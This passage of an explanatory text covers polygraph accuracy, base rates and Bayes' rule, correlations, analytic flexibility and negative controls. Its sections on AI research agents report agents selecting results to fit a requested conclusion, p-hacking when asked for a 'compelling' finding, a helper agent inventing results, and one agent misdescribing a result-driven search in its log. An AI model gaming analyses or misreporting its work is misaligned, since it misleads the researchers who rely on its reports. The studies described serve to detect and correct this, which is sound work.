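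The review's opening chapter, *Lie Detection and the Polygraph*, describes three ways of choosing the questions. The oldest compares a suspect's reactions to questions like "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" and "Is today Monday?", though an innocent suspect may well react more to an accusation than to the day of the week. The comparison question technique tries to solve this with a question that makes almost everyone uneasy, such as whether they have ever stolen a small object from work. In theory, an innocent person worries more about that question than about the one on the bank, and the robber does the reverse.

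In a concealed information test, the examiner asks about details that only the culprit and the investigators know, such as whether a burglar got in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has one chance in five of reacting most to the right answer, and one in 625 of doing so on four such questions. This reasoning is much sounder, but the test needs a particular crime with known details, so it cannot show whether any of 10,000 employees is a spy.

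Before the test, the examiner interviews the person and may try to convince them that the machine will catch any lie. Some examiners ask for a lie about something trivial and then show that the polygraph detected it, occasionally using a trick. The examiner also forms an impression of the person's honesty, which can influence how they run the test and read the chart.

### Marston, Larson and Keeler

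In 1915 William Moulton Marston, a graduate student at Harvard, began using blood pressure to detect lies. According to Marston's son, the idea came from Marston's wife, Elizabeth, who remarked that her blood pressure seemed to climb when she got mad or excited. Her remark should have been a warning, since people get angry and excited without lying. John Shepard, who reviewed Marston's work for the National Research Council in 1917, objected that "the same results would be caused by so many different circumstances" that nobody could judge an individual case.

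Marston later wrote that his test had been right in 97 of 100 criminal cases in Boston. In 1923 a court refused to hear his evidence in a murder trial, *Frye v. United States*. By 1938 he was appearing in magazine advertisements, using a lie detector to compare Gillette razor blades with other brands.

In 1921 John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, with a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that recorded several of these signals continuously. His chief hoped it would replace the beatings police used to get confessions. *The Lie Detectors* (Alder, 2009) recounts that Larson used it to investigate a theft in a college sorority and later married the victim. But as Larson continued testing, he found an alarming error rate, and he eventually called the polygraph his "Frankenstein's monster", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Creator of One of the First 'Lie Detectors'*.

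His former colleague Leonarde Keeler had fewer doubts. He patented a version of the machine and sold it to businesses and the government. From 1946 he tested all 690 employees of a contractor at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee. Many of them lost their jobs, and the testing programme ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion.

### What the 2003 review found

The committee based its accuracy estimate on 57 studies. It judged that most of the relevant research fell below the main American science agencies' standard for funding.

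The National Research Council measured the polygraph's accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar has a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. The 81% that Wang and Kosinski reported for pairs of men's photographs is the same kind of figure. The council found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 tests, and 0.89 in seven studies of real investigations. Results varied a great deal between studies. At a setting that wrongly failed about 10% of truthful people, the test caught 43% of the liars in one study and 100% in another.

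The committee thought these figures were too high. In the laboratory, volunteers lied about mock crimes and had little to lose if caught. Studies of real investigations often relied on confessions to establish who had lied. If a guilty suspect passes the test, the police may stop questioning him, so he never confesses and the mistake never enters the study.

The committee concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could separate liars from truthful people "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Examiners argue that the laboratory studies understate accuracy, because a real criminal has more to fear than a volunteer. But an innocent person facing a false accusation also has more to fear, and the committee found no good evidence that higher stakes make the tests more accurate.

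Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. An employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not be sure what counts. The committee therefore expected screening to be less accurate, though it had very little direct evidence.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what screening could achieve, the committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with a polygraph that had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research supports. The results depend on the threshold, meaning how suspicious a chart must look for the person to fail.

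| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to accuse few loyal people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

At the first setting, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is 8 ÷ 1,606, or about one in 200. This is the test's positive predictive value, the share of those flagged who have the trait. At the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an examiner who passed everyone without testing them would be right about 99.9%, since only 10 in 10,000 are spies.

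The same calculation works for any test. It needs the base rate, the sensitivity (the share of people with the trait whom the test flags) and the false positive rate (the share of people without the trait whom it flags). The number of people flagged correctly is the population × base rate × sensitivity. The number flagged wrongly is the population × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels the population and leaves Bayes' rule:

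positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

For the spies, the positive predictive value is (0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.16), or 0.5%. If police used the same polygraph at the same setting on 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, it would flag 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, which gives a positive predictive value of 83%. A detective may therefore reasonably think that the polygraph works, while a security officer using the same test accuses about 200 loyal people for every spy it flags. The National Research Council found that the base rate mattered far more than the accuracy or the threshold.

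Another way to calculate this is to divide the sensitivity by the false positive rate. Here 0.8 ÷ 0.16 is 5, so failing the test multiplies the odds that someone is guilty by 5. Even odds for a suspect become 5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 for an employee become 5 to 999.

A second test on the 1,606 people would multiply the odds by five again only if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. Someone whose heart races at any accusation will probably fail both times. Doctors who screen for a rare disease can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but the committee noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up. It recommended that agencies, if they use the polygraph at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its screening programme in light of the review, according to the Congressional Research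 Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

Supporters of the polygraph now put the accuracy of the comparison question technique at 90% or more, as *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reports. That accuracy would make a real difference to a criminal investigation but very little to screening. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a test that was right about 90% of spies and 90% of loyal employees would catch nine spies and wrongly accuse 999 people.

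### A detector that is right 89.5% of the time

The same arithmetic applies to software that reads faces. Wu and Zhang's network put 89.5% of its photographs in the right group. A hypothetical detector is right 89.5% of the time, both for people with a trait and for people without it. Someone runs it on 10,000 people, 50 of whom have the trait.

- Of the 50 with the trait, it flags 0.895 × 50, or about 45, and misses five.
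- Of the 9,950 without it, it wrongly flags 0.105 × 9,950, or about 1,045.

So the detector flags 1,090 people, of whom about 4% have the trait. It would need to be 99.5% accurate for half of the people it flags to have the trait. When a detector is equally accurate for people with and without the trait, a flagged person is more likely than not to have it only if the error rate is lower than the base rate, the share of people tested who have the trait. Checking this requires both rates, but sellers of detectors often give only one.

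### Leak hunts in 2025 and 2026

American agencies are again using the polygraph to find out who is talking to journalists. The Washington Examiner's *What are polygraphs and why is the Trump administration using them?* (2025) reported in April 2025 that top cabinet officials were using it to find leakers. In the summer of 2026, after the media reported classified details of American weapons stockpiles, investigators tested several dozen people, including some of the country's highest-ranking officers. Nobody failed the questions about leaking, according to two sources who spoke to CBS News for *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026). In September, Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026) described tests on the military's Joint Staff. By November the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials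 with the polygraph, according to McHardy's *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (2026).

A leak hunt has a better base rate than a search for spies, because leaks are more common and investigators may know that only a few people had access to the information. Even so, investigators learn little about who leaked if everyone passes. Suppose they tested 50 people, including the leaker, with the committee's hypothetical polygraph. If they set it to catch 80% of liars, all 49 innocent people would pass only about once in 5,000 tries. If they set it to accuse few people, all 49 would pass 83% of the time, but the leaker would also pass 80% of the time. A clean result therefore suggests a lenient setting, and investigators who started with a 50% suspicion that the leaker was in the group should lower it only to about 45%.

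*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides showing that by July 2026 the Pentagon was also preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When Defense News asked about criticisms of the plan, the agency that vets people for security clearances said that its polygraph research did not include chatbots, facial expressions or voice analysis. It did not mention other models in the slides that look for deceptive patterns in language. The committee's arithmetic would apply to these models too, because it depends only on the error rates and the base rate.

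### Deterrence and confessions

Some defenders of the polygraph do not rely on its accuracy. McCuin (2017), a retired Army Reserve officer who favoured testing White House security staff, quoted a friend in the intelligence community who called the machine "little more than a prop". On this view, the threat of a test is enough to make people confess or give themselves away. It may also deter leaks and discourage people with something to hide from applying for sensitive jobs.

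The National Research Council committee accepted that the polygraph probably has some value of this kind. But it noted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and that nothing showed real polygraphs drawing more confessions than inert machines that people believed were polygraphs. If the benefit comes from people's belief in the machine, a convincing fake would provide it too.

This defence could justify giving someone a polygraph test, but it does not justify treating the chart as evidence against them. Investigators can check a confession against other facts. If the person confesses nothing, investigators have only a failed test, which is probably wrong.

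The benefit also depends on people overrating the machine, and officials can overrate it as well. The committee worried that agencies would relax other precautions around employees who had passed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, got through his polygraph tests. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, warns about the apparent certainty of the tests in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. Deterrence is likely to be weakest for trained spies, who have the most reason to learn how poorly the test works and how to beat it.

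### Traits that come in degrees

Someone either is or is not a spy, but a trait like conscientiousness comes in degrees. Studies of such traits usually report a correlation, which is harder to turn into a statement about one person. The Photo Big 5 scores, for example, correlated at 0.14 to 0.36 with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire.

One way to interpret a correlation is to ask how often a person who scores above the median is also above the median in the trait. If the score and the trait are both normally distributed, and jointly so, the answer for a correlation of r is

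chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. In standard units, a person's trait equals r × score + √(1 − r²) × everything else, where "everything else" is unrelated to the score. Plot each person with the score on one axis and everything else on the other, and the points form a round cloud. The share of people in any wedge drawn from the centre then depends only on the wedge's angle. People with above-median scores fill half the circle, an angle of π. Those who are also above the median in the trait fill a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(r), and dividing that by π gives the formula.

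| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Chance that a high scorer is above the median in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.14 | 2% | 54% |
| 0.36 | 13% | 62% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

If a firm rejected every applicant whose photo score fell below the median, about 46% of those rejected would be in the upper half for conscientiousness at a correlation of 0.14, and about 38% at 0.36. Conscientiousness here is measured by the applicants' questionnaire answers, not their behaviour at work.

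Extreme scores are more informative. With a correlation of 0.36, someone who scores two standard deviations above average, as about one person in 44 does, has a 78% chance of being above the median in the trait. With a correlation of 0.14, the chance is only 61%.

*What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, by the psychologist René Mõttus (2022), splits people into a low, a middle and a high third on each measure. A random guess about someone's third is right 33.3% of the time. Knowing their third for conscientiousness improves a guess about their job performance by 7.2 percentage points and a guess about their health by 1.4 points. For correlations typical of psychology, about 40% of people who are low or high on one measure are in the same third on the other. A middling score on one measure is almost uninformative about the other.

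An effect can be well established and still be small. In nearly 300 tests, people trying to spot lies without a machine were right about 54% of the time on average, a result that *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* describes as highly statistically significant. Researchers can be sure that people do better than chance, but 54% is too low to justify accusing a colleague of lying.

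### When a weak measure is useful

Weak measures are more useful for comparing large groups than for judging one person, because individual errors largely cancel out in an average. Suppose two classes of 10,000 graduates differ in average conscientiousness by 0.3 standard deviations, and a photo score has a correlation of 0.14 with that trait. If the score tracks differences between the classes as it does between individuals, their average scores will differ by 0.14 × 0.3, or 0.042 standard deviations. Chance would typically produce a gap of only √(2 ÷ 10,000), or 0.014, so the difference should be detectable. With classes of 100, chance would typically produce a gap of 0.14, which would hide the difference. Averaging does not remove confounds, such as one class having used a better photographer.

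A weak score can also be useful to someone who makes many decisions. An employer who hires only from the top half on a score with a correlation of 0.14 gets staff who are, on average, about 0.11 standard deviations more conscientious than the applicant pool. Over thousands of hires, the employer might gain enough to justify the price of the software, but the conscientious applicants it rejects are worse off.

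## How many analyses were tried? Research done by AI agents

The polygraph calculations took the machine's error rates as given. Statistical tests have error rates too, but these hold only if the analyst chooses the analysis before seeing the data. The analyst has to decide whom to include, how to measure the outcome, what to adjust for and which statistic to report, and each decision may have several defensible answers. The freedom to choose among them is called analytic flexibility. Morton and Tiedemann used it, probably without noticing, when Morton compared average skull sizes and Tiedemann compared the ranges.

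Four decisions with three options each allow 3⁴, or 81, different analyses of the same data. Few people would have the patience to run them all, but an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, can do it in minutes and report only one.

### One success among many attempts

Researchers usually summarise the strength of a result with a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result significant, or positive, when its p-value is 0.05 or less. A sound test of a false hypothesis therefore comes out positive 5% of the time. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real effect.

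Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and each test has a power of 80%. It will find 40 of the true ones, and about 48 of the 950 false ones will come out positive by chance. So only about 46% of the positive results are true. This percentage is the positive predictive value, applied here to hypotheses instead of employees.

Now suppose the agent tries five independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports a success if any is positive. It will find almost all the true hypotheses, because it misses one only if all five fail. But the chance that a false hypothesis produces a positive result rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

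| Analyses tried per hypothesis | True hypotheses reported | False hypotheses reported | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 2 | 48 | 93 | 34% |
| 5 | 50 | 215 | 19% |
| 20 | 50 | 609 | 8% |

With enough analyses, the agent would report every hypothesis as a success, and only 5% of those successes would be true, the same share as before any testing. John Ioannidis used this kind of arithmetic in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false.

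A reader who sees only "p = 0.03" cannot tell which row of the table the result came from. Trying five analyses does no harm if the reader knows about it and requires a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. In this example, that stricter threshold would cut the false reports to about 47 and still detect 49 of the true hypotheses. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so they produce fewer extra false positives than independent analyses would, but an agent may run hundreds of them.

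In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both could use only defensible methods, but they could vary the sample, the adjustments and the way they scored depression. The first agent reported p = 0.0006 and the second p = 0.855.

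These results conflict less than they seem. The first agent estimated that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire. The second agent's 95% confidence interval, converted to the same units, ran from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen an analysis too imprecise to rule out this tiny effect. Someone who read only one of the two reports would have concluded that vitamin D matters or that it doesn't, depending on which one they read.

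### The illusion of objectivity

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett sorted scientists' hopes for AI into four visions in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). An "Oracle" would digest the literature and suggest hypotheses, a "Surrogate" would generate data in place of human participants, a "Quant" would analyse datasets too large for people, and an "Arbiter" would judge papers. Scientists expected all four to make research more productive and more objective.

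Messeri and Crockett argue that these hopes make scientists prone to illusions of understanding, in which people believe they understand more about the world than they do. They describe three. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may believe they can explain it. Scientists may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent everyone's, although it reflects the standpoints of its developers and training data.

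The third illusion resembles the old hope for mechanical objectivity. Building a tool can involve hundreds of judgements, which Messeri and Crockett say then vanish "behind the objective sheen of a quantitative model". They support their argument with experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective and where human bias was unwelcome. Scientific research fits that description, but the experiments did not measure how often scientists are misled.

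Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* (2025) that AI could do more harm than good without clear protocols for catching errors. Messeri and Crockett returned to the subject in 2026 with *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*. They cite evidence that papers using AI tools cover a narrower set of established questions. They also worry that if AI does the routine work, junior scientists will never learn what reasonable data look like and so will be unable to supervise the AI.

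*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) adds that the harm can occur without anyone being under an illusion. An institution can credit a polished text as research even when everyone there knows that a model produced it by predicting words.

Some researchers already take precautions. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), an almost entirely AI-written paper on training neural networks, cites Messeri and Crockett in the one section its human researchers wrote. The researchers checked the proofs and experiment logs by hand and told the agent to weaken or remove claims that lacked full support.

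### Forty runs on one question

A 2022 project gave 73 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each agent 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs and no human help. Each run produced a plan, the code, a set of estimates and a written conclusion.

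When given neutral instructions, the agents mostly agreed with the human teams. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates over its 20 runs and Codex produced 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. The most common result in all three groups was an estimate that could not be distinguished from zero. Eight of 72 human teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, as did two of Claude Code's runs and three of Codex's.

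Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried about three times as many models, which is some evidence against the fear that AI will narrow research. But both agents used a narrower range of countries than the human teams did, and their models resembled each other more than they resembled human ones.

Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the instructions in two ways. In one version, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. In the other, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

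| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Told that it holds the belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed the agents' methods more than their answers. Claude Code tended to add countries and simplify its models, while Codex tended to make its models more elaborate. The average estimate hardly changed for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Human teams that favoured tougher immigration policy had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. However, twenty runs are too few to establish any single change in method or to rule out a moderate shift in verdicts.

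The instruction to select supporting results barely changed Claude Code's estimates. The share that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Someone who checked only the estimates would have found almost nothing wrong, but 18 of the 20 runs now declared that the data supported the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in interpretation, the step where the agent turns many estimates into one verdict.

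They attribute the change to missing rules for what would count as support. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's plans stated such a rule in advance, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Only eight plans did so when the agent was told to find support, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, since at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have been among the 18 that declared support. The agent wrote those rules after reading the instruction, and a few were loose. One run counted 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction as enough.

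Claude Code was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it misleads people unprompted. But someone who reads only the conclusion would not see the instruction. Human researchers' conclusions can also differ from their results. Among the original 73 teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

Findings about agents also go out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, Jiacheng Miao and colleagues reported that agents given pro- or anti-immigration personas produced estimates that matched those personas. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich repeated the experiment in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) and saw the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched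 its persona.

### An idea and one program for it

An agent tests a machine learning idea by writing a program that carries it out, so the score is for that program, and another program for the same idea may do better or worse. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wrote a fixed description of each idea, such as filtering out uninformative features, and had AI models write many separate programs from it. The study covered 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks that involved classifying rows of a table.

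In a typical case, 12 programs implementing one idea scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on the same 160 test items. The difference is only two items, but it could easily mislead an agent that compares ideas by fractions of a point.

On 18 of the tasks, Ning and colleagues compared two ways an agent could respond to a strong result, which were to keep the winning program or to conclude that the idea was good and write new programs for it. They chose ideas by the average score of five programs, kept the best program for the chosen idea, and tested it on held-out data alongside 12 new programs for the same idea. They did this with two ways of writing programs, one limited to four calls to the model and the other a freer editing session.

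| Gain over the baseline, in percentage points of accuracy | Limited calls | Freer session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.45 |

More than half of the gain in each column was specific to the selected program. These programs did well on new data, so someone who wanted to use one would be right to keep it, but crediting the idea with the whole gain would be a mistake.

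The median difference was much smaller than these averages, at about 0.03 points with limited calls and 0.02 in the freer session. Among programs in the freer session that a model had judged faithful to the idea, removing a single task cut the average difference from 0.33 points to 0.01. In the study's main tests, averaging several programs did not lead to a significantly better choice of idea than relying on one. So the audit is decent evidence that a winning program's score overstates how good its idea is, but little evidence that agents often choose the wrong idea as a result.

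### Agents that dropped their best claims

Much of this work stems from a fear that an agent will keep searching until it finds something impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had $3,000 in model credit and six days, including a one-day extension. Before the runs, the team asked its collaborators what they expected. Seven of the 11 who answered thought the agent would cherry-pick results or "p-hack" (adjust an analysis until its result is statistically significant).

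The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Both agents began with marketable claims and replaced them with negative results when the experiments failed. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent caught it.

This is encouraging, but the negative results were weak. The scientists who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, failed, and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A test with a power of 20% misses a real effect four times in five, so a failed test, even if honestly reported, may be little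 evidence about whether the effect exists.

David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought its results came from choices made after the fact, another case of analytic flexibility. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembles cheating, because it is an easy way to finish. The agents had to submit a paper. The study shows that p-hacking is not inevitable, but two projects are too few to show how common it is.

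### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues show how much an AI agent's findings can depend on what it is asked for. They simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect. They gave agents the data and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose among outcomes such as earnings, debt and health, measured after six or 12 months, and could restrict the sample. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. An agent that ran independent tests and reported only the best result would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

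Earlier statisticians could rarely correct for such searches, because nobody can rerun a human analyst who has forgotten the first attempt. An agent can start afresh as often as someone wishes. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a method that works as follows:

1. The researcher gives the agent a prompt and the data. The agent chooses an analysis, writes code for it and reports a p-value.
2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data, without repeating anyone within a sample.
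3. The researcher runs the agent's original code on each sample and sorts the samples into two piles. The favourable pile holds those in which the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported. The other pile holds the rest.
4. The researcher resets the agent and gives it the original prompt with samples from each pile. Each new run chooses its own analysis, and only afterwards compares it with the original.
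5. The researcher counts how often the new runs choose the original analysis in each pile.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both piles, its choice did not depend on the result, and the p-value can stand. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value is too small. Writing p for the reported p-value, a for the share of runs that choose the analysis in the favourable pile and b for the share in the other,

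corrected p-value = (p × a) ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

This is Bayes' rule in the same form as the positive predictive value.

For example, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data and asked for the most compelling finding for a policy briefing. It reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). When the researchers replayed it, it chose that analysis in 79 of 500 samples where the analysis gave a p-value this small (15.8%) and in 32 of 500 others (6.4%). If immigration had no effect, about 123 of every 10,000 datasets would give a p-value this small, and the agent would report the analysis for about 19 of them. It would also report it for about 632 of the other 9,877. About 19 of the 651 reported results, or 3%, would therefore have a p-value this small. This makes the corrected p-value about 0.03, more than twice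 the original but still significant.

The agent tried six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate". Its own account would have hidden this selection, because the agent described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model".

In the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, about what a 5% threshold should allow. On data from three real studies with a made-up or randomly reassigned treatment, it fell from 97% to 5.9%. But when the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect only 49.5% of the time, while a test of employment chosen in advance would have detected one 78.8% of the time.

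Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests on their own, but Gunsilius and colleagues found these corrections unreliable. GPT-6.1-Sol, analysing an American study of minimum wages, counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053. On smaller samples of the same data it counted between 6 and 194 analyses, so the size of the correction depended on what the agent happened to try. In the simulated trials, agents often corrected their results but never returned the corrected p-value as the headline result.

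The replay method also assumes that the agent accurately describes its analyses, and that it chooses them in much the same way with small samples as with the full data. The method can fail to give an estimate when the agent rarely repeats its choice, as happened in 19 of 99 simulated trials. It does not account for a person who rewrites the prompt after a disappointing result. Nor does it remove confounds. Wu and Zhang's network would have separated their two sets of photographs just as well if they had fixed every step in advance.

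### What to ask for

Most readers cannot replay an agent thousands of times, but they can ask for the log of every analysis. The log should be an automatic record of the commands the agent ran, since the agent's own summary may be as unreliable as GPT-6-Luna's. It should also include the prompts and any discarded earlier runs. A firm considering face-scoring software can ask the seller how many traits and facial measurements it tried before finding one that predicted good ratings.

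A plan fixed in advance is better still, because it prevents the problem and keeps more of the test's power. The plan should name the main analysis and the rule for turning its result into a verdict. Neither the person who wants the answer nor the agent should be able to change that rule later. Fixing the plan before the analysis matters more than how long before. Ning and colleagues recorded that they had fixed their selection rules 73 seconds before the final evaluation began.

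The third thing to request is the range of results from all the defensible analyses, including those that came out the other way. In the runs where Claude Code had to find support for the immigration hypothesis, on average about three quarters of its estimates were not significantly negative. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought the results were nearly unanimous.

If nobody can supply any of this, Fa and Culjak advise treating the result as a hypothesis. They also think that an agent that can easily produce an analysis can just as easily try to refute it, and that journals should expect to see the attempt.

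## Has the machine been tested where the answer is known? Controls, trials and proof checking

A complete log of an AI agent's analyses does not show whether its method can tell a real effect from noise. One way to find out is to run the method on material where the answer is already known. If the material contains no effect, the test is a negative control, and a sound method should find none.

### The dead salmon

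In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then analysed the scan as if the fish had been a human volunteer.

The analysis software divides a scan into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for a change in signal while the photographs are on the screen. Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001. Of the 8,064 voxels they searched, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

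That threshold lets through one false positive per 1,000 tests on average, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be more than 99.9%. The salmon probably had 16 partly because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, which makes false positives come in clumps. For the same reason, the common safeguard of ignoring active voxels unless several touched gave little protection. A human scan can have 130,000 voxels, which would produce about 130 false positives at this threshold.

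The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the salmon, that is 0.05 ÷ 8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods. One limits the chance of getting any false positive at all, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Both left the salmon with no active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

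The major software packages already offered such corrections. But in their journal article on the experiment, Bennett and colleagues reported that only 193 of the 260 brain-scan studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage*, or 74%, had used one. At a conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers who skipped the corrections did not want to lose results, since a stricter threshold also hides some real effects.

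A negative control only catches errors that would also occur in the control. For example, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels on their photographs of criminals and non-criminals, but this could not show whether their models relied on smiles or photo sources. A better control would have compared two groups of men without convictions, using police photographs for one group and photographs from company websites for the other. A program that could distinguish those groups would have been detecting the source of the photographs.

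### Neural networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who try to explain neural networks have the same problem. The negative control here is a network with random weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts. Such a network has learned nothing, so a tool for detecting what a network has learned should find nothing in it. Earlier researchers had found that several popular tools fail this test. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, and they can look just as convincing after the weights are randomised.

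One demonstration in the paper fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, a well-known language model, with random weights. Many of the model's internal signals correlated with whether a review was positive, with p-values below 0.05. Correcting for the number of tests removes these results, as it did for the salmon.

Correction does not help with a second problem, which is that a result can beat guessing because of information already in the network's input. Researchers often train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict some property of a text from a network's internal numbers. In one study, probes on the trained version of BERT could tell positive reviews from negative ones far better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. Probes on the trained network did not do significantly better than probes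 on the random ones at any layer. A review's words already indicate whether it is positive, and a random network preserves that information.

The proposed remedy is to compare every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks. If a researcher builds B of them, and k do at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Some findings pass this test. In another language model, a probe could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of that information was already present in the first layer, before the network had done any processing, but the probe did clearly better on the trained network's last layers than on those of the randomised networks.

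Passing the test shows that the network learned something, but an explanation of how it works may still be wrong. Suppose two units in a network each copy the input, and the output switches on if either unit does. A researcher who disables the second unit sees no change and concludes that the first controls the output. Another researcher disables the first and concludes that the second does. To discover that both matter, someone has to force each unit on while the input is off.

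A buyer of face-scoring software can use the same control. If the seller offers a heat map as evidence that the program focuses on the brow and jaw, the buyer can ask for the same map from a copy of the program with random weights. If the two maps look alike, the seller's map is not evidence of how the program makes its decisions.

### Leakage

A test on held-out data works only if nothing about the answers in that data reaches the model while researchers are building it. When something does, researchers call it leakage.

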